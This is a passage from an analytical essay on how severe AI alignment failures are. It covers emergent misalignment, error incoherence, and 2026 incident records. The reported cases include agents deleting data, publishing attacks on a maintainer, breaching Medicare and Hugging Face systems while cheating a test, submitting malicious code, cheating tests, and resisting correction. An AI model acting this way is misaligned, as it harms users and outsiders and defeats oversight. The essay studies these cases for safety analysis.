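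Catching one deceptive AI might also make people warier of the others, though developers might decide that one cake robot had gone wrong in an odd situation and that the rest were fine. Alexander became a little more hopeful after seeing how strongly people reacted to the fairly mild misbehaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The effects of an ordinary software defect can spread through connected systems, but engineers can usually trace the path, for example from a bad update to a crash to a grounded flight. An unintended disposition in a language model may appear in tasks with no obvious connection to its cause.

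*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples. Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on bad examples of one narrow kind, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduces the effect in Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Fine-tuning the model on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on MASK, a separate honesty test, from 56.3% to 46.2%.

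Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment spreads unevenly across evaluation questions. They also found that the changes fine-tuning made to a model's internal activity on the training examples overlapped considerably with those on the evaluation questions, which may help explain why training on a narrow task has such broad effects. When they varied the training schedule, they found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere.

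The kind of bad examples a model is trained on affects how it misbehaves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) discusses earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tended to make harmful recommendations. Researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment, and their explanations are hard to compare because the evidence for them comes from different models, data and training methods.

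These experiments don't show that emergent misalignment is severe. The researchers deliberately chose bad training data and graded answers to test questions, where a bad answer harms nobody. The effect was also easy to detect. Misalignment may be partly predictable too, since Zhang and colleagues could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

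The experiments weaken a common reason for calling a defect minor, that it affects only a minor feature. If a spreadsheet gives bad results in one rarely used function, its owner can avoid that function, but avoiding financial questions may not be enough when a model has learned to give reckless financial advice, because it may also behave badly on other subjects.

### Correcting code and retraining a model

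A programmer who finds a mistake in ordinary code can often identify the exact lines that caused it, correct them, and add a test that will fail if anyone brings the mistake back. Large technology companies release software full of bugs and fix them as problems come up, which is workable because hardly any of the bugs kill anyone.

A language model's unwanted behaviour mostly comes from its training data, and usually from the combined effect of many examples. FineWeb, one public collection of training text, contains about 11 trillion words, far more than anyone could read. Developers can rarely identify the examples behind a particular behaviour, so they train the model further to discourage it. They can check that the behaviour has stopped on the prompts they try, but a differently worded prompt may bring it back.

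*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes two failures that illustrate the contrast. The reversed sign had dramatic effects but was a simple error that the researchers could correct in the code. The second failure was milder but harder to fix. The researchers trained models to summarise online posts and news articles by rewarding summaries that people preferred, and the models learned to copy from the originals. One model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for posts and 98% of the time for articles, yet raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for posts and 84% for articles.

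The code worked as written. The problem was in the ratings, because raters could work quickly by mainly checking whether text was copied, and the researchers didn't notice them doing so. To fix this, the researchers would have to change how people rated the summaries, collect new ratings and retrain the model, without being sure what it would learn next. The failure was benign, and copying even made the summaries more accurate.

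OpenAI had a similar problem with an early version of ChatGPT. Dung points out that the company trained it specifically to avoid false and offensive answers, and had strong commercial reasons to succeed. In January 2023, ChatGPT still produced both, including the claim that 47 is larger than 64.

The contrast is less sharp than it first appears. Some ordinary defects are very hard to find, repairs can introduce new ones, and attackers kept exploiting Log4Shell long after programmers had corrected the code. Repairing a model can have broad effects, just as bad training can. The researchers who fine-tuned Llama on risky financial data later tried to undo the damage by shifting its internal activity towards a pattern associated with honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports honesty scores of 79.4% and 74.6% for the two methods they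 tried, well above the original model's 56.3%.

But the share of misaligned answers fell only from 40.7% to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with the other. A developer who measured only honesty would have thought the model was better than it was originally, although at least a fifth of its answers were still misaligned.

### Inconsistent mistakes on hard tasks

The case for treating alignment failures like ordinary defects is stronger if AI systems rarely pursue any unintended aim for long. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail in consistent ways. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

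error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* measures how much its answers differ from each other. *Error incoherence* is variance divided by total error. In the next table, three invented models recommend a drug dose when the right answer is 10 mg.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
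| Always 12 mg | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 mg or 12 mg, equally often | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 11 mg or 13 mg, equally often | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

A model's errors should be mostly bias if it consistently pursues an unintended aim, and mostly variance if it is merely unreliable.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Part of the reason is that harder tasks take longer. But even on the same question, a model's longer attempts were much less consistent than its shorter ones, though about as accurate.

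The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the models improved faster at aiming for the right target than at reaching it reliably.

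If these results carry over to advanced AI, its failures may look more like industrial accidents than deliberate plots. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

Inconsistent errors have two advantages over consistent ones. The first is that they mostly cancel. If an agent makes 10,000 payments and gets each one wrong by $1 in a random direction, the total is typically off by about $100, compared with $10,000 if the errors all go in the same direction. The second is that people can reduce inconsistent errors by averaging several attempts. Hägele and colleagues combined up to 32 answers from one model and found that the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same.

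Neither advantage helps much with irreversible actions. Errors that delete a database or cause a reactor meltdown don't cancel out, and their damage can't be averaged away. Inconsistent errors would make AI failures more like ordinary defects, but ordinary defects can also cause enormous losses in tightly coupled or highly autonomous systems. The study therefore offers some support for step 3 and much less for step 5, the claim that the total risk is small.

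The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with the word's usual meaning, because it describes the kind of errors a model makes, however rare they are. A model that almost never failed could therefore have highly incoherent errors and still pursue an aim very effectively, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent because it does the same thing every time. The post also objects that the study largely assumes away models that deceive people on purpose, and that in most of its experiments, larger models' errors are more consistent than smaller models' errors or equally consistent.

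The researchers agreed with some of these points. One replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured, and that some of their writing had overstated what it implied for alignment. They still consider the link with longer reasoning their most robust finding. That finding concerns models from 2025 or earlier, and much more capable models have appeared since.

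A limit that matters more for severity is that the study's tasks had clear right answers, so training had little chance to reward the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues worry that where developers do reward the wrong thing, the resulting failures would come to account for most errors as models become more capable, because such models would make few others. These failures would be consistent, like those of the boat-racing agent.

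### Capability and harm

Dung argues that the risk from misalignment grows as AI becomes more capable, because more capable systems can do more harm if they are misaligned and may also be harder to align. Dung bases this argument mainly on the boat-racing agent and ChatGPT.

Dung first separates misalignment from incompetence. A chess program that plays badly and loses isn't misaligned, because it is still trying to win. The boat-racing agent is different, because finding its endless circle was harder than racing would have been. A less capable agent might have missed the circle and raced as intended. So a system can start to fail because it has improved, even though nobody has made a new mistake in its design.

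IBM's customers could expect a program to become more reliable as programmers removed the defects that caused the most failures. But if developers make an AI more capable without correcting a flaw in its reward, its earlier failure record may describe a system that had not yet discovered how to exploit that flaw.

More capable systems may also be harder to check. People can easily see that a boat is going in circles, but they would find it much harder to judge whether an AI that surpasses them at science is producing real discoveries or plausible nonsense. Finally, ordinary defects don't interfere with their own repair, but Dung argues that a very capable AI would have reasons to resist correction, since it is less likely to achieve its aims if people change those aims or turn it off.

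Steam power is a simpler example of a new ability creating a new kind of failure. Thomas Savery's steam pump of 1698 was stationary, so it needed no brakes. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769, and it reportedly ran into a wall. Even a complete record of pump failures would not have included a collision like this.

Dung also gives two reasons why the risk might be lower than this suggests. Misaligned systems tend to be less useful, so people have less reason to deploy them. And some misalignment shrinks as models improve, because a more capable model can learn more reliably from people's ratings. For example, today's chatbots rarely misjudge which of two numbers is larger. But a system that hides its aims would seem useful, so the first reason is weakest for the most dangerous systems.

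Dung claims that a more capable system can do more harm if it is misaligned, and that misalignment becomes harder to prevent. The first claim is much less likely to be wrong than the second. Expected harm depends on both how much harm a misaligned system could do and how likely misalignment is. If each generation of AI could do ten times as much harm when misaligned, developers would have to make misalignment more than ten times rarer with each generation to reduce the expected harm.

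Dung's argument would be weaker if more capable models exploited faulty rewards less often, even when they could easily do so, or if developers could predict a new model's specific failures before training it. Dung also accepts that very intelligent systems might adopt reasonable values on their own, that AI which surpasses humans in many important domains might be impossible, and that people might decide not to build such AI.

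Good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence than any of these, because an aligned model and a model that hides its aims would both behave well. To tell them apart, researchers would need a reliable way to inspect a model's aims directly, or tests that the model couldn't distinguish from real use.

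## How severe recorded alignment failures have been

By late 2026, researchers, companies and journalists had recorded well over a thousand alignment failures, most of which did little lasting harm. This fits step 4 of the argument. But hardly any of the records measure harm directly, and several of the most serious cases happened between June and October 2026.

### 698 incidents from posts on X

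People who see an AI agent misbehave often post a screenshot on X. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searched such posts for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that the AI's users or developers didn't intend. It also counted behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

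Their keyword search found 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model narrowed these to 183,420, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each remaining post from 0 to 9. Of these, 895 posts, about one in 205, scored 5 or more. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents. One of them, in which an agent deleted a user's emails and ignored orders to stop, accounted for 112 posts.

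| Score out of 9 | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 516 | 73.9% |
| 6 | 152 | 21.8% |
| 7 | 29 | 4.2% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 9 | 0 | 0% |

The scores in this table mainly reflect how strong and credible the evidence is, and seriousness affects them only at the higher levels. The table therefore does not establish that most incidents were mild or that none was extreme. A 6 means strong evidence of behaviour that was limited in scope, while an 8 also requires behaviour that was more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert.

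Under the scoring instructions, a post with no transcript should get a 0, even if it describes an agent wiping a hospital's records. A well-documented minor lie can therefore score higher than a poorly documented disaster. The model is also instructed to pick the lower score when in doubt and to make 9s exceptionally rare, so the instructions partly explain the lack of high scores.

### The harm scores

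Claude also gave each post a separate harm score, which is much closer to severity as defined here.

| Harm score | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0, none | No bad consequences |
| 1, very low | A result nobody wanted, but nothing to correct |
| 2, low | Routine correction |
| 3, medium | Unusual effort, such as specialist help |
| 4, high | Severe or disruptive harm, or help from outside |
| 5, very high | Widespread, severe and persistent harm |
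| 6, catastrophic | Global harm that nobody can repair |

*Scheming in the wild* doesn't report how many incidents received each harm score. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write only that most of the harm was limited, low in severity or easy to recover from, with a few moderately severe exceptions, and that they found no catastrophic incidents. In their instructions, the harm scale has seven levels, but the list of answers Claude could return has only five and stops at "very high".

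Their explanation for the mild results is that agents so far work mostly with code and data, where people can often restore a backup. The exceptions include some costly mistakes:

- Claude Code deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' work.
- A user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted an entire drive, including years of photographs and client work.
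- An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 worth of tokens to a stranger who had asked for far less, and the token's price fell by 60%.

In the most severe case, a lawsuit alleges that an OpenAI chatbot encouraged a vulnerable person's paranoid beliefs before a murder-suicide. If the allegation is true, this failure was not benign. The chatbot probably wasn't scheming, as the researchers acknowledge, but an unintended tendency to agree with delusions is an alignment failure even if the chatbot hides nothing.

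The researchers found it hard to show that any of the more severe harms came from scheming. Misunderstood instructions could explain the deletions, for example. So the most harmful incidents in their data look more like Knight Capital's malfunctioning order router than like an AI pursuing a secret plan.

### The matplotlib agent

The one incident that scored 8 happened in February 2026. An AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which didn't include anything like this.

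The incident scored highly because the agent took several steps to pressure a person who had stood in its way, and because the evidence was good. The known damage was an attack on one person's reputation. That is hard to undo completely, but someone who lost years of photographs might reasonably consider their loss worse.

### More incidents, but not every month

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month of the study to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and posts reacting negatively to AI rose 1.3-fold. Growth in general discussion of misbehaving AI therefore doesn't explain the increase in incidents.

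The increase in posts about agents misbehaving could still have other causes. Companies released many new agents during those months, more people used them, and users may have become better at documenting what went wrong. Nobody knows how many interactions the posts came from, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues can't say whether a typical agent became more likely to misbehave.

The project, now the Loss of Control Observatory, counted 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026; roughly, "Report says 1,664 AI loss-of-control incidents recorded in 2026, with July up 93.76%"). The near doubling made headlines, but July was no worse than the month to 12 March if the observatory still counts in the same way.

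Most of the newer incidents also did no significant harm, though a growing proportion showed more severe signs of deception, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

### OpenAI's zero

In March 2026, OpenAI reported on its monitoring of the coding agents its staff use. Across tens of millions of sessions, the monitor had raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level.

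With no highest-level failures in 10 million sessions, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 in 10 million on their rate. That rate is low, but it would still produce an average of 30 such failures in the next 100 million sessions.

The bound also depends on assumptions that are doubtful here:

- The sessions are independent. Many of them ran the same model on similar work, so they provide less evidence than 10 million separate trials would.
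- Future sessions resemble past ones. OpenAI keeps introducing more capable models and giving them longer tasks.
- The monitor catches every failure and rates it correctly. If it catches only a tenth of the worst ones, the bound rises to 3 in a million.

The blog thezvi discusses OpenAI's account of a model it built to work alone for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had missed. In one case, it published research results on the public site GitHub, although it had been told to share them only inside the company. The direct consequences were mild and even useful, since six later record-setting entries in a public contest built on the published work. OpenAI still paused access to the model until it had added new tests and safeguards.

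### METR's 44 incidents

METR has collected 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* reports that 25 involved both exceeding the task's limits and some form of deception, and that in five the agent's actions could have fooled a user who looked closely.

METR grades these incidents by how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent, not by how much harm it did. This is useful for judging safeguards, but an incident could rank high on METR's scale without having caused any harm.

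### Worse cases from the summer of 2026

The matplotlib agent embarrassed one person. Within five months, AI agents had broken into the systems of a government and several companies.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in September and said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). The agent may also have compromised three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

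Albanese described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that OpenAI didn't tell the government until September. So the harm appears to have been small, but the people responsible for the portal spent about three months without knowing they had anything to fix.

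In early July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent spent days inside its network, trying to cheat on one of OpenAI's internal tests, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2026). OpenAI said the same episode compromised four accounts at four other companies, including the New York firm Modal.

Also in July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without some of its usual safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". As in the matplotlib case, an AI pressured a person who could accept or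 reject its code, but this code was malicious and could have harmed everyone who used the project if it had been accepted.

OpenAI has since published ten more cases, bringing the total to 19, most of them from May or June. It released six in September under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*) and four in October. OpenAI rated two of the October cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

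A more recent case did no known harm. In October, the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task, and the agents attacked the live website of Epoch AI, a research group. Neely (2026) noted in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that nobody was hurt and that both organisations chose to publish what had happened.

These cases are far less severe than the worst outcomes AI developers worry about. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of at least hundreds of billions of dollars. The $270,000 loss would have to occur about 370,000 times to total $100 billion.

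The recorded failures look more serious when judged by what the agents were able to do. Safety experts suggested that the July breach might mean OpenAI had already crossed its own internal red lines (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Software engineers can likewise rate a bug by the damage it has done or by the damage it could do, and the two ratings may differ widely.

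In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology rated the Hugging Face breach, the British test and similar incidents at Anthropic as Level 2 on its scale for loss of control over AI. The institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines Level 2 as isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point the same way. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across different deployments, and measurable harm first appears in the description of Level 4. The scale therefore mostly measures how widespread the warning signs are. The hundreds of incidents on X arguably already meet the description of Level 3.

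### Incident databases

General databases of AI incidents cover many more kinds of harm, but they don't isolate alignment failures. For example, a recent entry in the AI Incident Database (number 1,697) concerns a police officer who reportedly tracked a woman and her romantic partners by misusing a licence-plate reader that worked as intended.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to grade the harm in reports from this database. That is the right kind of measurement, but the reports include misuse and ordinary accidents, so we can't treat the share of severe incidents as the share of alignment failures that are severe.

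These databases also rely heavily on the news. Journalists tend to cover a death or a large loss and ignore a coding agent that lied about saving a file. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they collected from X. News coverage probably makes the average AI failure look more harmful than it is.

Even the number of incidents is uncertain. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that groups news stories into incidents, but counting its entries would not give an accurate total. The Hugging Face breach has two entries, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) and OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), while the observatory's 300 or so incidents from July share a single entry, OECD's *Record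 Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

### What companies choose to report

Much of what is known about the most serious cases comes from the companies responsible, which don't report everything. From mid-May 2026, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language forum about coding. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI learned of the edits but decided not to announce them because it considered the case similar to ones it had already shared. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, Reuters later found that the agents had used ten more websites in a similar way. The effect on those sites was closer to spam than to hacking.

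No rule clearly required OpenAI to publish the wiki case. OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But those reports go to regulators, not the public, and misalignment that causes no measurable harm fits none of the categories, as The Next Web explains in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

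Self-reporting could distort the record in either direction. Companies have no duty to publish their mildest failures, and leaving those out would make failures look worse on average than they are. Companies also have good reasons to keep quiet about the most embarrassing ones, which would have the opposite effect.

METR's access to company information has similar limits. Four companies took part in the assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR announcing it. They could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't very relevant to its conclusions. It also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't notice.

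### Failures that nobody caught

Companies have missed some failures. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, AI developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Citing Axios, *AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes by late September. The episodes greatly outnumber the published cases, though some may turn out to be harmless or not to be failures at all.

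Undetected failures differ systematically from detected ones. METR reports that the agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence in any of its 44 incidents, so routine checks could have caught them all. This is reassuring about those 44, but an incident in which the agent did erase the evidence would probably not have been included in the collection.

Posts on X have the same weakness, because a user has to notice the failure, recognise it as odd and be free to talk about it. Programmers who use coding agents are more likely to report failures than patients or schoolchildren, and employees may be unable to share what happens at work.

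AI models also did much of the detecting and grading. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the posts on X, including posts about Claude. METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to place incidents within its grades, and seven of the incidents came from Anthropic's report on that model. OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 Thinking model to monitor its coding agents. Kim and colleagues found that, on test questions, a model tends to overlook mistakes that it would make itself.

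To check the evidence scores for X, two human experts and Claude scored the same 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their combined judgment at 0.77. *Scheming in the wild* reports no such check of the harm scores.

Better records would help explain failures as well as count them. A screenshot usually shows what an agent did but may not show why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and make them available to investigators. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do.

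### Agents that couldn't do worse

The record may also be mild because the agents lacked the ability to do much damage. METR examined whether agents inside AI companies in February and March 2026 could have started a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could have started a small one but couldn't have made it hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

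Old incidents are a poor guide to how much harm new models could do. An agent that ignores an instruction and loses a file may have the same unintended disposition as one that ignores an instruction and breaks into a company. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect the same tendencies to do more harm as companies give agents control of infrastructure and larger sums of money.

### A familiar pattern

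Records of alignment failures resemble bug trackers in that most entries seem mild, one event can generate many reports, and people disagree about ratings. The most prominent score in each also measures something other than harm, which tends to be urgency in bug trackers and is mostly evidence in the score for posts on X.

But a bug tracker tries to list each defect once, while these lists can include several failures with the same cause. Six of the incidents on X were cases of Claude deleting different users' data between December 2025 and March 2026. They might all have come from one unintended disposition or from six different mistakes. Most of the failures people noticed did limited damage, but the data can't show how many dispositions are harmless.

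The incident records also contain too few monetary losses to estimate a tail exponent, so we can't tell from them whether alignment failures are heavy-tailed. If the 698 incidents were independent and representative, finding no catastrophe among them would, by the rule of three, give a rough upper bound of 3/698, or about 1 in 230, on the catastrophic share. We can be confident that no global catastrophe has happened, because one would hardly have escaped notice, but the sample can't show that the next few thousand incidents will be as mild.

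### Whether severity is rising

The most serious incidents from the summer of 2026 were worse than those in the study that ended in March. The earlier incidents mostly affected the people using the agent, while the later ones affected outsiders, including a government and at least five companies. The later incidents also involved more capable agents.

However, worse extremes don't prove that the typical failure has become worse. When there are more incidents, the worst one tends to be more harmful, even if the distribution of harm hasn't changed. If harm follows a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.1, a 4.9-fold rise in the number of incidents would make the median worst case about 4.2 times as harmful, while the typical incident stayed the same. With a tail exponent of 0.7, it would be nearly ten times as harmful.

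Some of the apparent rise may also come from people looking harder. The Hugging Face breach led companies to search their old logs, where they found earlier incidents. Several of the worst cases happened during tests, some of which deliberately removed safeguards that customers' agents would have had.

Newer Claude models attacked less often when the UK AI Security Institute replayed its July scenario, which is slight evidence of improvement. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so it isn't clear whether their behaviour had improved or they were just recognising the test more often.

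The Loss of Control Observatory could help answer the question by publishing how many incidents fall into each harm level every month, if it still scores every incident for harm. A rising share at levels 3 and above would be much better evidence than a rising total, especially if people checked a sample of the scores.
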